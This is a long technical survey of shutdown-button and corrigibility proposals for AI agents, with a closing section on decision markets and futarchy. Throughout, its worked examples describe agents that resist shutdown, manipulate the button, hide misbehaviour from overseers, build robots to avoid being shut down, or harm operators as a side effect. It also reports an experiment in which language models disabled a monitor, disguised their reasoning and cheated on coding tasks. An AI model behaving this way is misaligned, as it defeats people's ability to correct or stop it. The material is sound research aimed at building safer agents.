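Subagent 1 is certain that nobody will press the button, and subagent 2 is certain that somebody will. Because each expects to win, they agree to let the button's state decide which of them takes control afterwards. Until then, neither accepts a plan that it considers worse than the default. Subagent 2 would veto a helper that pursued u1 and ignored the button, because that helper would do badly under u2 after a press.

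Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Human Control*, commented that the proposal closely resembles Taylor's. The main difference is that Taylor adds the two goals with fixed weights. With a weight of 0.865 on the working goal, Taylor's agent commits everything to paperclips at once, even though under the shutdown goal this is worth 0 and waiting is worth 8. In the proposal, if the default action is worth 5 under both goals, subagent 2 vetoes that plan and accepts waiting. The veto protects the shutdown goal no matter how unlikely the designers think a button press is.

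The protection depends on the default action. Doing nothing is an obvious default, but the shutdown goal may reward it. If doing nothing is worth 10 under u2, subagent 2 vetoes waiting as well, and the agent never does any work. johnswentworth lists this among the unsolved problems, along with how to divide bargaining power between the subagents and how to stop one of them from breaking out and acting alone. The subagents also have to agree with people about what counts as pressing the button. Neither subagent tries to keep the button working or its operators alive, so the agent might kill the operators as a side effect.

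For a button that people can press at any time, the proposal adds a subagent for each possible moment of the first press. One commenter worried that a subagent expecting an early shutdown would veto every long-term investment. The reply was that this depends on u2, which doesn't have to value the investment as u1 does. Another commenter pointed out that a veto becomes more likely when the method covers many different instructions. If 500 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a plan, at least one would object 99.3% of the time. Subagents with nearly the same goals would probably object to the same plans, so the problem is less serious for neighbouring moments than for unrelated instructions.

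### The lottery objection

A commenter argued that the two subagents would still agree to manipulate the button. Someone has entered the agent in a lottery, and winning would bring it many paperclips and make it harder to shut down. The commenter thought that both subagents would want nobody to press the button after a win, and supported this with three equally likely cases:

- **A:** people press the button, and u1 and u2 are both 0.
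- **B:** people don't press the button, and u1 and u2 are both 0.
- **C:** the agent gains control of the button, u1 is 6 and u2 is −6.

The agent has to decide in advance whether to press the button in case C. If it plans to leave the button unpressed, "unpressed" covers B and C, so the average of u1 is (0 + 6)/2 = 3. "Pressed" covers only A, so the average of u2 is 0. If it plans to press the button, these averages fall to 0 and −3. Both subagents therefore prefer to leave the button unpressed in case C, which means they have agreed to control the button.

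But these are conditional averages, and the proposal uses do(). The intervention sets the button from outside, so it leaves each case with a probability of 1/3:

| In case C, the agent | u1 given unpressed | u2 given pressed | u1 under do(unpressed) | u2 under do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| presses the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| leaves it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Under do(), the agent's policy for case C makes no difference to either subagent, so they have nothing to gain from the bargain. The commenter accepted this and agreed that the argument had assumed ordinary conditioning. The argument uses the same lottery trick that defeated the 2015 formula, and the trick fails here for the same reason it fails against any agent that plans with do(s=0).

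The commenter still saw two flaws. First, the agent as a whole can't give a sensible probability of a press, since one subagent assigns it 0 and the other assigns it 1. Second, both subagents have a strong incentive to read the button correctly, but neither has an incentive to keep it within people's reach. They might prefer a button in a vault, surrounded by sensors, where no one could touch it or block the sensors.

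### What an edited model still has to get right

Editing the agent's model has several practical advantages over using a rare event. The agent doesn't depend on a random device that someone has to guard. Its designers don't have to keep its utility exactly constant in all the ordinary worlds, because its goal is no longer multiplied by a tiny probability. The method also works when the event has no chance of happening, unlike Armstrong's 2010 correction. For example, Holtman's oracle can plan for a blank screen even if nobody will ever see one.

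Editing the model leaves the agent with mistaken beliefs about causes. An agent that plans with do(pressed) misjudges what the overseers saw, just as an agent with Taylor's die does. Taylor pointed out that the agent with two subagents would lose money to anyone who knew that people usually press the button for a reason. A reply suggested correcting the agent's overall probabilities by adding a third subagent that would use the unedited model to bet against the other two. But nobody had shown that this subagent wouldn't bring back the incentive to influence the button.

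The designers also have to find the right part of the model to edit. This is easiest for Holtman, who mostly edits things the designers built themselves, such as the agent's operating mode, its reward function and the text on its screen. A physical button is harder to find in a model the agent has learned, and a person's wish to press it is harder still. *Stop button* suggests using one model for physics and another for people, so that designers could replace the model of people without disturbing the rest, but leaves open how to build this.

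If the learned model is wrong about the causes, the edit may have no effect. Suppose overseers always frown before they press the button, and the agent has learned that frowns lead directly to shutdown. After the button is set to "unpressed" in this model, the agent still expects to shut down with probability 0.135 and would still give up as much as 0.85 units of utility to hide its misbehaviour. If a mechanism held the real button up, the agent would see overseers frown and find itself still running, which would correct the mistake. An oracle gets this kind of evidence regularly if one answer in a hundred is erased. An agent almost never gets it if a die roll triggers the intervention once in a million runs, and editing the agent's model never provides it.

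## Other ways to remove the incentive to influence the button

Some designs change when each goal applies, or which outcomes the agent compares, without altering the agent's model or tying its goal to a rare event. The agent's beliefs stay accurate, but it may still act as if it believed something else, and some of the earlier problems with bets and lotteries return.

### Keeping each goal's probability fixed

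Armstrong's "translation" counterfactual starts with a button that decides between two goals. The AI pursues R0 if somebody presses it and R1 if nobody does, and at first each has a probability of 1/2. The AI then does something that raises the probability of a press to 3/4. Under the translation, it now pursues R1 after some of the presses, just often enough to keep each goal at 1/2:

| | Before the AI's action | After it |
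|---|---|---|
| Pressed, and the AI pursues R0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pressed, but the AI pursues R1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Not pressed, and the AI pursues R1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The AI correctly expects a press with probability 3/4 and draws the usual conclusions from a press. It has no unlikely event to bet on. But the button is less effective, because the AI now ignores one press in three.

The same rule discourages an agent from hiding misbehaviour. In the running example, hiding it cuts the probability of a press from 0.135 to 0.05. To keep the probability of shutdown at 0.135, the agent would have to shut down in about 9% of the cases where nobody pressed the button, so it would gain no extra running time.

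However, the translation fixes only the total probability of each goal, and the agent can still choose which worlds each goal applies to. Suppose the button has a 1/2 probability of being pressed. The agent can build an arm that takes over the button and presses it only if a coin lands tails. The total probability of a press doesn't change, so the translation corrects nothing, but R1 now applies only after heads. If heads is worth 10 under R1 and the coin doesn't matter under R0, the arm raises the agent's expected utility from 2.5 to 5. The lottery trick therefore works here, much as it did for the chess agent that swapped its rewards.

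Armstrong's stratified indifference is meant to stop an AI from gaining by making people's choice of its goal depend on other events. In his example, people are equally likely to choose goal u or goal v, and the AI has a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. If the ticket wins, the AI can raise the chosen goal to 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. If the AI leaves the choice alone, it expects 0.1 under u and 0.55 under v, for an average of 0.325. Suppose the designers compensate the AI for any change in the odds, so that each goal always counts for half. The AI can still arrange for people to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses, which raises its score to 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75.

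Under stratified indifference, the AI works out which goal people would have chosen if it had taken a default action, and scores each world by that goal:

```
score(a) = P(u | default) · E[u; a]   over worlds where people would have chosen u
         + P(v | default) · E[v; a]   over worlds where people would have chosen v
```

In the worlds where people would have chosen u, the ticket still wins only one time in ten, so u is worth 0.1 on average. In the other worlds, a win now makes people choose u, so the AI raises u and leaves v at 0.5. The trick scores 0.3, less than the 0.325 the AI gets for leaving people alone.

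This AI in effect believes that people will choose as they would have chosen after the default action. Unlike an agent that plans with do(B), it keeps the connection between their choice and their reasons. But the actual choice matters to it only as evidence of the hypothetical one. It has no reason to keep the button working, and may ignore a press that its own behaviour provoked, as can happen with the policy counterfactual. Armstrong also noted that it would want to rewrite itself unless the designers added further compensation.

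### Compensation for a change of goal

Armstrong and O’Rourke also considered an agent that should pursue a reward R until time t and another reward, R′, afterwards, without preparing for the change. Just after t, it receives a corrective reward:

C = V*(R) − V(R′; π)

Here V*(R) is the most R the agent could expect if it kept its old goal, given everything that has happened so far. V(R′; π) is what it expects to earn under the new goal by following its own policy π. Before the change, the agent expects a total of

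V(R′; π) + C = V*(R),

so it acts as an ordinary maximiser of R. After the change, C is a fixed sum and only R′ is left to pursue.

For the wristband robot, R counts the fines for wrong wristbands and R′ counts the drinks. The correction cancels whatever extra wristbands would earn at the bar. Giving everybody a wristband then loses 1/200 per attendee in fines, while guessing by appearance loses only 1/300, so the robot guesses.

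The lottery trick fails if the designers use the same correction for a change that follows a button press. If an agent arranges for a press after a losing ticket, it receives the value of R with a losing ticket, because the formula starts from what has actually happened. The 2015 formula instead averaged over the worlds where nobody pressed the button.

But the agent acts as if its old goal will last, so it would still buy supplies for next month even when people are about to shut it down. V*(R) also depends on how people would treat an agent that kept its old goal after they had tried to change it. If they would attack it, the agent has a reason to prepare its defences beforehand, as it does with Taylor's die.

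The correction also gives the agent no reason, before the change, to care how well it will later pursue R′, because its expected total is V*(R) either way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an agent that deleted C would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) · V(R′; π), for a small ε. The total is then V*(R) + ε · V(R′; π), which gives the agent a slight reason to pursue R′ well.

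It also gives the agent a slight reason to start early. Compared with guessing, giving everyone a wristband earns the robot 0.495 more per attendee from drinks and loses it 1/600 more in fines. If ε is above about 1/300, the robot gives everyone a wristband again. The designers would have to know roughly how much the robot can gain from drinks, which the correction was supposed to make unnecessary.

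### Comparing lives of the same length

A fixed reward for shutting down has to exactly match the value of continuing to run, because an expected-utility maximiser can rank any two outcomes. In 2025 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents that don't rank some pairs of outcomes.

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley's agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. In this proposal, an agent counts as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. People can have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley's agent would keep choosing at random between a short life and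 a long one, however much either was improved.

In practice, an agent can never be certain when people will shut it down, so every action leaves some chance of every length. Thornley argues that a competent agent doesn't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. This agent therefore won't pay to make one length more likely than another. With a few more conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule called Neutrality+. The agent considers how good each action would be given each length, and ignores how the action changes the probabilities of the lengths:

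score(a) = Σ w(l) · E[u | length l; a], summed over the possible lengths l.

The designers set the weights w(l) in advance, through the way they scale utility for different lengths.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues give an example in which a language model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It can spend some effort on making an early shutdown less likely, which lowers the quality of the speech. With equal weights, the scores are:

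| | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Expected score | Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 (60% chance) | 9 (40% chance) | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Change the odds | 3 (30% chance) | 8 (70% chance) | 6.5 | 5.5 |

An ordinary maximiser changes the odds. An agent with Neutrality+ leaves them alone, because changing them makes the speech worse at either length.

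This agent in effect believes that it cannot influence when people will shut it down. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save money and make plans, but wouldn't try to avoid death. The agent can still protect itself from damage, because only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory. A rubbish-collecting robot would wait for a gap in the traffic, since being run over would stop it working without shortening its trajectory.

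Thornley sees an advantage here over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which act as if nobody will ever shut them down. Suppose again that the agent can buy supplies for 8 units that will be worth 10 if it is still running next month. It gives equal weight to losing 8 if people shut it down and gaining 2 if they don't. The average is −3, so it doesn't buy the supplies. This is the right decision if the real chance of shutdown is one half.

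### What the length of a life reveals

The expression E[u | length l; a] uses ordinary conditioning. In the running example, the probability that the overseers have seen misbehaviour is 0.67 given an early shutdown and 0.01 given a long life. The agent uses both figures, so it turns down the bet about the overseers that Taylor's agent accepts after a press. If the weights match the real probabilities of 0.135 and 0.865, its overall estimate is the correct 0.10.

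Conditioning also brings back the lottery trick. Suppose the agent buys the same one-in-a-million ticket as before and builds the device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, and that nobody else presses the button. A long life then means the ticket won, so it is worth 499,989, and a short life is worth −11. With equal weights on the two lengths, the plan scores 249,989, although the agent almost certainly loses 11 units and shuts down. Planning with do(length = l) would prevent the trick here too.

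Thornley accepts that Neutrality+ allows this, and gives an example in which the agent resists shutdown. A coin toss will tell the agent whether it can earn an extra $3 by running until step 4. After bad news, it runs until then anyway and ends with $2. After good news, there is an 80% chance that people shut it down at step 3, again with $2. Otherwise it ends with $5. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that protects it only after good news, cutting that 80% to 20%:

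```
long life without the robot:  (0.5 · 2 + 0.1 · 5) / 0.6 = 2.50
long life with the robot:     (0.5 · 2 + 0.4 · 5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.33
```

A short life is worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if it is cheap enough.

Thornley doesn't expect such plans to be much of a problem. The agent has to commit itself before the news arrives, because afterwards resisting shutdown would only mean spending resources to change the odds. Commitments also take resources. With equal weights, the robot isn't worth building if it costs more than about 42 cents. If a commitment takes few resources, the agent will choose the version that takes the fewest, which probably doesn't include hiding the commitment, so people can notice and step in. An agent that can commit itself with few resources will also usually do best by shutting itself down after all but the very best news, which is fairly harmless.

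Thornley's replies are more convincing about safety than about usefulness. The last one fits the lottery example well, since that agent almost always shuts itself down. But the agent is also useless almost all the time, and an extra 10 units would hardly discourage it from a plan that scores 249,989.

Survival can also be evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose an agent makes one paperclip if people shut it down early and three if they don't. If it resists, it makes none if it is still shut down early, but expects to make ten if it survives, because surviving would show that it was powerful. With equal weights on early shutdown and survival, resisting scores 5 and allowing shutdown scores 2. Thornley replies that surviving without resisting is also good news, because it suggests that people approve of what the agent is doing. And surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger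 evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail. These replies seem plausible, but they depend on what the agent believes about itself and about people.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Thornley's agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose a command has arrived and will fail only one time in a million. An agent that gives success and failure equal weight would give up 8 units for supplies that would be worth 20 if it survived, because −8 and 12 average out to 2. It would almost certainly lose the 8 units. The failed command serves as the rare event, although nobody has installed a random device. If the command fails, people have also tried to stop the agent and failed, so Taylor's second objection may apply as well.

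### The price of ignoring the odds

The agent can also be reckless, because it ignores its influence on when people shut it down. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of an early shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. The agent steals because theft gives it $1 more whether it is shut down early ($2 instead of $1) or later ($102 instead of $101). When the actual chances of shutdown are taken into account, honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3.

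Thornley replies that this agent at least lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike stealing and try again. This works as long as people notice the damage in time and it is small enough to repair.

Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. You will either go to jail or not, and in either case you'd be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replies to this kind of objection that the argument fails only for people who would rather stay out of jail, while this agent has no preference between a short life and a long one. That answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but Thorstad's main complaint is that the designers lose useful work, and they may well prefer a longer life for the agent.

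Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and illustrates it with a simple game. The agent has two steps to collect coins, but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. Thornley's agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so it plays the short game half the time even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad thinks designers should find out how serious shutdown resistance is before they accept such a loss.

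Cullen and colleagues tested whether training can produce this kind of agent. Their method gives a model a series of similar tasks and reduces its reward for lengths it has already chosen often. The model cannot see its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose lengths at random and do good work at each. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts that offered a good and a bad result at each of two lengths. Before training, Qwen chose the longer life with probability 0.995 and Llama with probability 0.789. After training, both probabilities were close to one half, and both models almost always chose the good results.

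They then gave the models 500 prompts of a new kind, like the one about the mayor's speech:

| | Average probability of changing the odds | Prompts where changing them was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to choices the models had never practised. But under Thornley's rule an agent should never change the odds in these cases, and the trained models would still do so about a quarter of the time if they sampled their choices from these probabilities.

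### A request that the agent may refuse

Hudson's corrigibility transformation doesn't need a rare event. It gives the agent a free choice to refuse any shutdown command or other change to its goal. *defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's less technical account, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. Every action a then has two versions, a0, which refuses updates, and a1, which accepts them. The agent receives

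```
reward for a0 = Q(a0)
reward for a1 = Q(a0) + δ
```

where Q(a0) is how well the original goal is predicted to do if the agent takes action a and refuses all updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. It receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action cannot affect the score.

Suppose, as before, that continuing to work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and people press the button with probability 0.135. Blocking the button loses 0.5 units and δ is 0.1:

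| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept | 8.65 | 10.1 |
| Block the button, then refuse | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Block the button, then accept | 9.5 | 9.6 |

Under the original goal, the agent would rather refuse the command, which takes no effort, than block it, which takes a lot. Under the transformed goal, it does the same work but accepts the command. It has no reason to get the button pressed, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a command arrives.

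In the earlier designs, a rare event made it possible for a command to have no effect. Here the agent can make a command have no effect by refusing it, which it can do at any time. The agent in effect believes that it will refuse every update, and its other beliefs stay accurate. Because the agent chooses whether to refuse, a refusal isn't evidence about a lottery draw, and the agent gains nothing from a device that presses the button after a losing ticket.

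However, a version of the businessperson's bet returns. Suppose the agent can take a bet that pays it a fortune if it refuses the next command but costs it everything it owns if it obeys. The score is calculated as if the agent will refuse, so the bet looks excellent. When the command comes, the agent obeys and loses everything. Like Holtman's agent, it would also buy supplies for next month no matter how likely people were to shut it down.

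Q(a0) also depends on how people would react to a refusal. If they would destroy an agent that refused a command, Q(a0) falls to 8.65, and hiding all misbehaviour would raise it to 9.5, so the agent would again have a reason to deceive its overseers. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* acknowledges that the agent still has an incentive to resist people who use unofficial methods to stop it. Hudson hopes that people will try the official methods first and then not need others. But the score describes a world where the agent has refused the official request, so people there would have a good reason to try something else. Hudson's stronger reply is that the real agent obeys the official button, so people can still use it to interrupt any attempt to seize power.

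The transformation can also cover helpers. It gives the agent a free choice to refuse updates on their behalf, and imposes a large penalty for building any that would not accept updates themselves. The designers must know which actions would create such helpers, and Hudson leaves a full definition for later work.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to solve coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and learned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time if their goal was simply to pass, and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. The transformed goal also reduced the rate at which they tried to disguise their reasoning from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time, as expected,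 since the method changes how an agent responds to correction and not what it wants. The test shows that models can follow such a goal when it is described to them, but not that training would give them the goal.

One reader of Hudson's account pointed out that a system has to learn what happens when it refuses updates, which seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson replied that designers could start with a model that already understands the world well, and that training any advanced agent outside a simulation raises similar difficulties. The accepting and refusing versions of an action also lead to the same results whenever nobody sends an update, so the system can learn from most of its experience whichever version it chose. For cases where someone does send an update, Hudson suggests that an agent that chooses to accept should sometimes refuse at random during training. These random refusals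 are needed only if the agent has to learn the value of refusing, in which case it may need quite a few.

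## Learners and markets that rely on randomly chosen decisions

Hudson's random refusals apply a more general method, in which a person or machine learns what an option does by sometimes choosing it at random and judging it by those trials. The random event then determines the decision itself, rather than what happens to a button or an answer. Economists and computer scientists have studied this method for markets that guide decisions, and decision theorists have studied it for agents that learn from their own actions.

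### A market on the chief executive

In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option, and the forecasts guide the choice. A board that is thinking of dismissing its chief executive could open two markets on the firm's future value, one that counts only if it dismisses the chief executive and one that counts only if it doesn't. The organisers refund the bets in the market that doesn't count.

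Suppose the firm will be worth 100 in good times and 50 in bad, each equally likely, and dismissal adds 5 either way. The board knows more than the traders about which times are coming. It dismisses with probability 0.9 in bad times and 0.1 in good. A dismissal is therefore a sign of bad times, and the fair prices are

```
dismissal:   0.9 · 55  + 0.1 · 105 = 60
keeping:     0.9 · 100 + 0.1 · 50  = 95
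```

Both prices are accurate forecasts, but anyone who compares them will think that dismissal lowers the firm's value by 35. If the board sometimes tosses a coin, and only bets on those decisions count, a dismissal reveals nothing about the times:

```
random dismissal:   0.5 · 55  + 0.5 · 105 = 80
random keeping:     0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · 50  = 75
```

The difference is now 5, the true effect. The coin does the job of the rare event X.

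The bets have to refer to the random decisions, just as the agent's utility had to refer to X in the shutdown designs. Making a few decisions at random isn't enough if every bet still counts. If the board tosses a coin 5% of the time, the ordinary prices move only to 61 and 94. More than 87.5% of its decisions would have to be random for the price for dismissal to be higher.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

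Those prices rely on traders reporting what they believe. But when forecasts determine the decision, a forecaster may do better by lying. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B.

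The expert can only improve the forecast for A, and nobody will ever score that forecast if the manager hires B. So the expert has a reason to pretend that B is incompetent. Suppose that the manager pays $1,000 for each unit by which an expert reduces the squared error of a forecast, and charges the same rate for making it worse. The expert can report honestly, or give 70% for A and a false 65% for B. The expected payments are:

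| The manager | Honest report | False report about B |
|---|---|---|
| always hires the favourite | $0 | $10 |
| hires the favourite 99% of the time | $0.10 | $9.68 |
| does the same, but divides each payment by the probability of that hire | $10 | −$12.50 |

Occasional random hiring barely helps by itself. The division in the last row removes the incentive to lie, because the probability of each hire then cancels out. If d(a) is the probability that the manager takes option a, and s(a) is the ordinary score for the forecast about it, the expected payment is

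Σ d(a) · E[s(a) | a] / d(a) = Σ E[s(a) | a], summed over the options a.

The expert can still change d(a) but no longer gains from doing so. If s rewards honesty in an ordinary prediction market, this payment rewards honesty about every option at once.

Chen and colleagues proved that such a payment rule exists if and only if every option always has some chance of being taken. The condition is necessary because two experts who disagree only about an option with no chance of being taken expect the same payment for any given report, so no rule can give each of them a strict incentive to report the truth. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already proved that no such rule exists for a manager who always takes the option with the best forecast. They also showed that such a manager can get a single expert to identify the best option honestly. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*,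 Chen and Kash extended the work on single experts to managers who choose at random.

The weighted payments grow as the chance of the random choice shrinks. If the manager hires A on the 1% chance, an honest expert receives $7,000 if A finishes on time and pays $13,000 if A doesn't. With a chance of one in a million, those sums become $70 million and $130 million. Chen and colleagues show that the manager's worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. In the earlier designs, X could be as rare as the designers liked because nobody has to pay out utility.

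The guarantee applies only to experts who want to maximize their average payment from the market and have no other stake in the decision. It also covers only one forecast at a time, so someone who trades repeatedly might mislead the others early on and profit from their mistakes later. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the method to markets where people trade securities instead of submitting forecasts for a score.

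The manager also has to hire the worse developer occasionally. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this by asking for forecasts of a proxy for the result, so that the manager can always take the option that looks best. This presumably works only if people can observe the proxy whatever the manager does and it is a good guide to the result.

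### The dispute over futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing by decision markets, a system he called futarchy. Traders would forecast how each policy would affect an agreed measure of welfare, and the government would adopt the policy forecast to do best. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* objected in 2015 that the prices would not measure the effects that policies cause. The objection attracted much more attention in 2025, when the blogger Dynomight published *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

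Dynomight argued that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the market closes, the organisers toss the coin with the higher price and refund the bets on the other. If someone will reveal before the close which way B always lands, a contract on B has almost no risk. If B always lands heads, the contract pays, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. Traders therefore pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads.

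When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders did bid B far above A, but the prices were right by the close, because the organisers had revealed the nature of coin B a day earlier. Dynomight answered with a version in which the error can last until the end. On any day, the market is as likely to close as it is to learn what coin B is. B's owners then get a toss if the market closes first, or if the news comes first and is good. The fair price of a contract on B is

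0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.59) ≈ 74 cents,

against 60 cents for A. If the market closes first, the organisers toss the wrong coin. They would do so even if B had only a 43% chance of always landing heads.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the market cancels bets on options that aren't chosen. A cancelled bet returns the same money whatever the option would have led to, so it can't reward anyone for being right about that option. This is essentially why Chen and colleagues need every option to have some chance of being chosen.

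Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he had discussed this bias since 1999 and that it arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. Organisers can avoid it by announcing the moment of decision just beforehand and by letting people with inside information trade. If board members traded on all they knew about the firm, the prices for dismissing and keeping the chief executive would be 105 and 100 in good times, and 55 and 50 in bad, so either pair would give the correct difference of 5. When the moment of decision is uncertain, Hanson suggests a separate market just before each possible moment, with waiting as a third option. In the coin example, waiting for the news about B might well have the highest price in that market.

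In the comments on Dynomight's essay, Nate Soares argued that a trader can safely overpay for a coin only while somebody else's better-informed bid will decide whether the organisers toss it. A trader whose own bid would trigger the toss has to believe that the contract is worth the price. Soares added that someone who accidentally pushed the price of a coin with a 40% chance of heads over a 50-cent threshold should sell at once, not conclude that others must know something. Dynomight agreed that a trader who knew they were bidding last would be honest, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second.

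*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market can create the bias without any outside information. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that markets approve such extravagance only in good times, they take approval as a sign of good times and bid up the contracts that pay after approval. The market then approves the statue, even though it lowers welfare.

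The essay's mathematical model assumes that approval goes with good times, without deriving this from how people trade. Suppose that the statue lowers the value of the firm in the first example by 5, and that traders expect approval with probability 0.9 in good times and 0.1 in bad. The prices are then 90 for approval and 55 for rejection. A market that follows these prices approves the statue in bad times too, so approval no longer indicates good times. Traders' belief that it does can survive only if their private information moves the prices later, as in Hanson's order of events. This could still happen often, since the market's purpose is to bring out private information.

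There is little evidence from real markets. Ford ran internal markets in the 2000s on whether possible car features would interest customers, and the low-priced features did even worse than their prices implied. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign that it had some merit. But Ford may have cancelled bets on features that it never showed to customers, which would explain much of the pattern even if traders made no such inference.

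### Which random decisions should count

Both sides accept that random decisions can reveal causal effects. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes a decision maker who rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to decide whether to change a policy. People who want to know the policy's effect look only at prices conditional on a double one, which would come up once in 36 decisions. In the chief executive example, those prices would be 80 and 75.

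Adopting policies at random could be very expensive, so Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have accepted. One reader asked whether the bets would have to refer specifically to the random rejections, and the example suggests that they would. If the board cancels 5% of its dismissals at random, the ordinary price for keeping the chief executive falls only from 95 to about 93. But if traders bet separately on those cancelled dismissals, the price is 0.9 · 50 + 0.1 · 100 = 55. Compared with 60 for the dismissals that go ahead, this gives the correct effect of 5 without the board having to dismiss anyone at random.

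Markets may be easier to manipulate if bets count only when the decision is made at random. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a bad contractor called Pork, Inc. competes with a better one. Officials choose between them at random 1% of the time, and bets count only in those cases. In the other cases, officials choose the firm with the higher price about 80% of the time. Pork can therefore inflate its own price and win the contract 79.2% of the time through the price's influence on officials, while losing its bets only 0.5% of the time. It would profit on average even if it risked about 158 times the value of the contract. An honest trader who bet against it would tie up money for a 0.5% chance of a payout.

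Dividing payments by the probability of the decision would restore the penalty for manipulation and the reward for opposing it, but traders would then need enough money to cover huge losses. A government that makes thousands of similar decisions could ease the problem by letting traders use the same money in many markets at once, because only a few of those markets would pay out.

The essay also claims that traders would price in the officials' response, so that the bets would no longer measure causal effects. This seems wrong when only random decisions count, because how officials choose the rest of the time does not affect what happens after a coin toss, unless the prices themselves affect welfare. The threat to these markets is that someone with an outside interest will pay to distort them, which Chen and colleagues assume does not happen.

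### Exploration

Caspar Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that futarchy in effect follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by conditioning on taking it. An agent that learns this way from its own history can make the same mistake as someone who compares the prices of 60 and 95. It also gets no evidence about actions it never takes, so it may never correct a false belief that an action is terrible.

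The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent ignores its preferences with a small probability ε and takes a random action. If it judges each action only by these trials, and nothing else depends on the randomness, it learns what the action causes. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) connects exploration to decision markets by using the markets as learners in problems where a learner sees only the result of the option it takes.

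Learning this way can be slow. The firm's value varies by 25 on either side of its average, which makes an effect of 5 hard to detect. The board would need about 200 random trials of each option before the difference was twice its standard error. If ε is 1%, it would have to make about 40,000 decisions to get that many trials. Traders who already understand the firm don't have to watch any trials, since they only need to know that a random decision could happen.

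Exploration can also be fatal. *Musings on Exploration* lists actions that nobody should try at random, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downwards near the ground. An agent that explores forever will eventually try them all. The post recommends experimenting only when the expected information is worth the risk, and asking a human about anything that might be an irreversible trap. One commenter doubted that any agent could reliably avoid every trap, because some traps look safe on all the available evidence.

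Agents that reason about their own programs have another reason to explore. If such an agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can also prove that the action would lead to disaster, because a false assumption implies anything. It might then reject the action because of that proof. Decision theorists avoid this with a "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes it. A consistent agent never triggers the rule, but having the rule keeps it from proving in advance what it will do. Exploration has much the same effect for an agent that uses probabilities, because it gives every action some probability of being taken.

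### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results mostly due to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which these remedies backfire. An agent at a bridge guarded by a troll receives 10 for crossing safely, 0 for not crossing and −10 if the troll blows up the bridge. The troll does this only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the version for exploring agents means a random trial or a contradiction in the agent's axioms of arithmetic.

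The agent nevertheless concludes that crossing always leads to an explosion:

1. Suppose that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose that it crosses anyway.
3. Staying yields 0, so it can't have crossed because that looked best. Either it was exploring or its axioms are inconsistent.
4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge.
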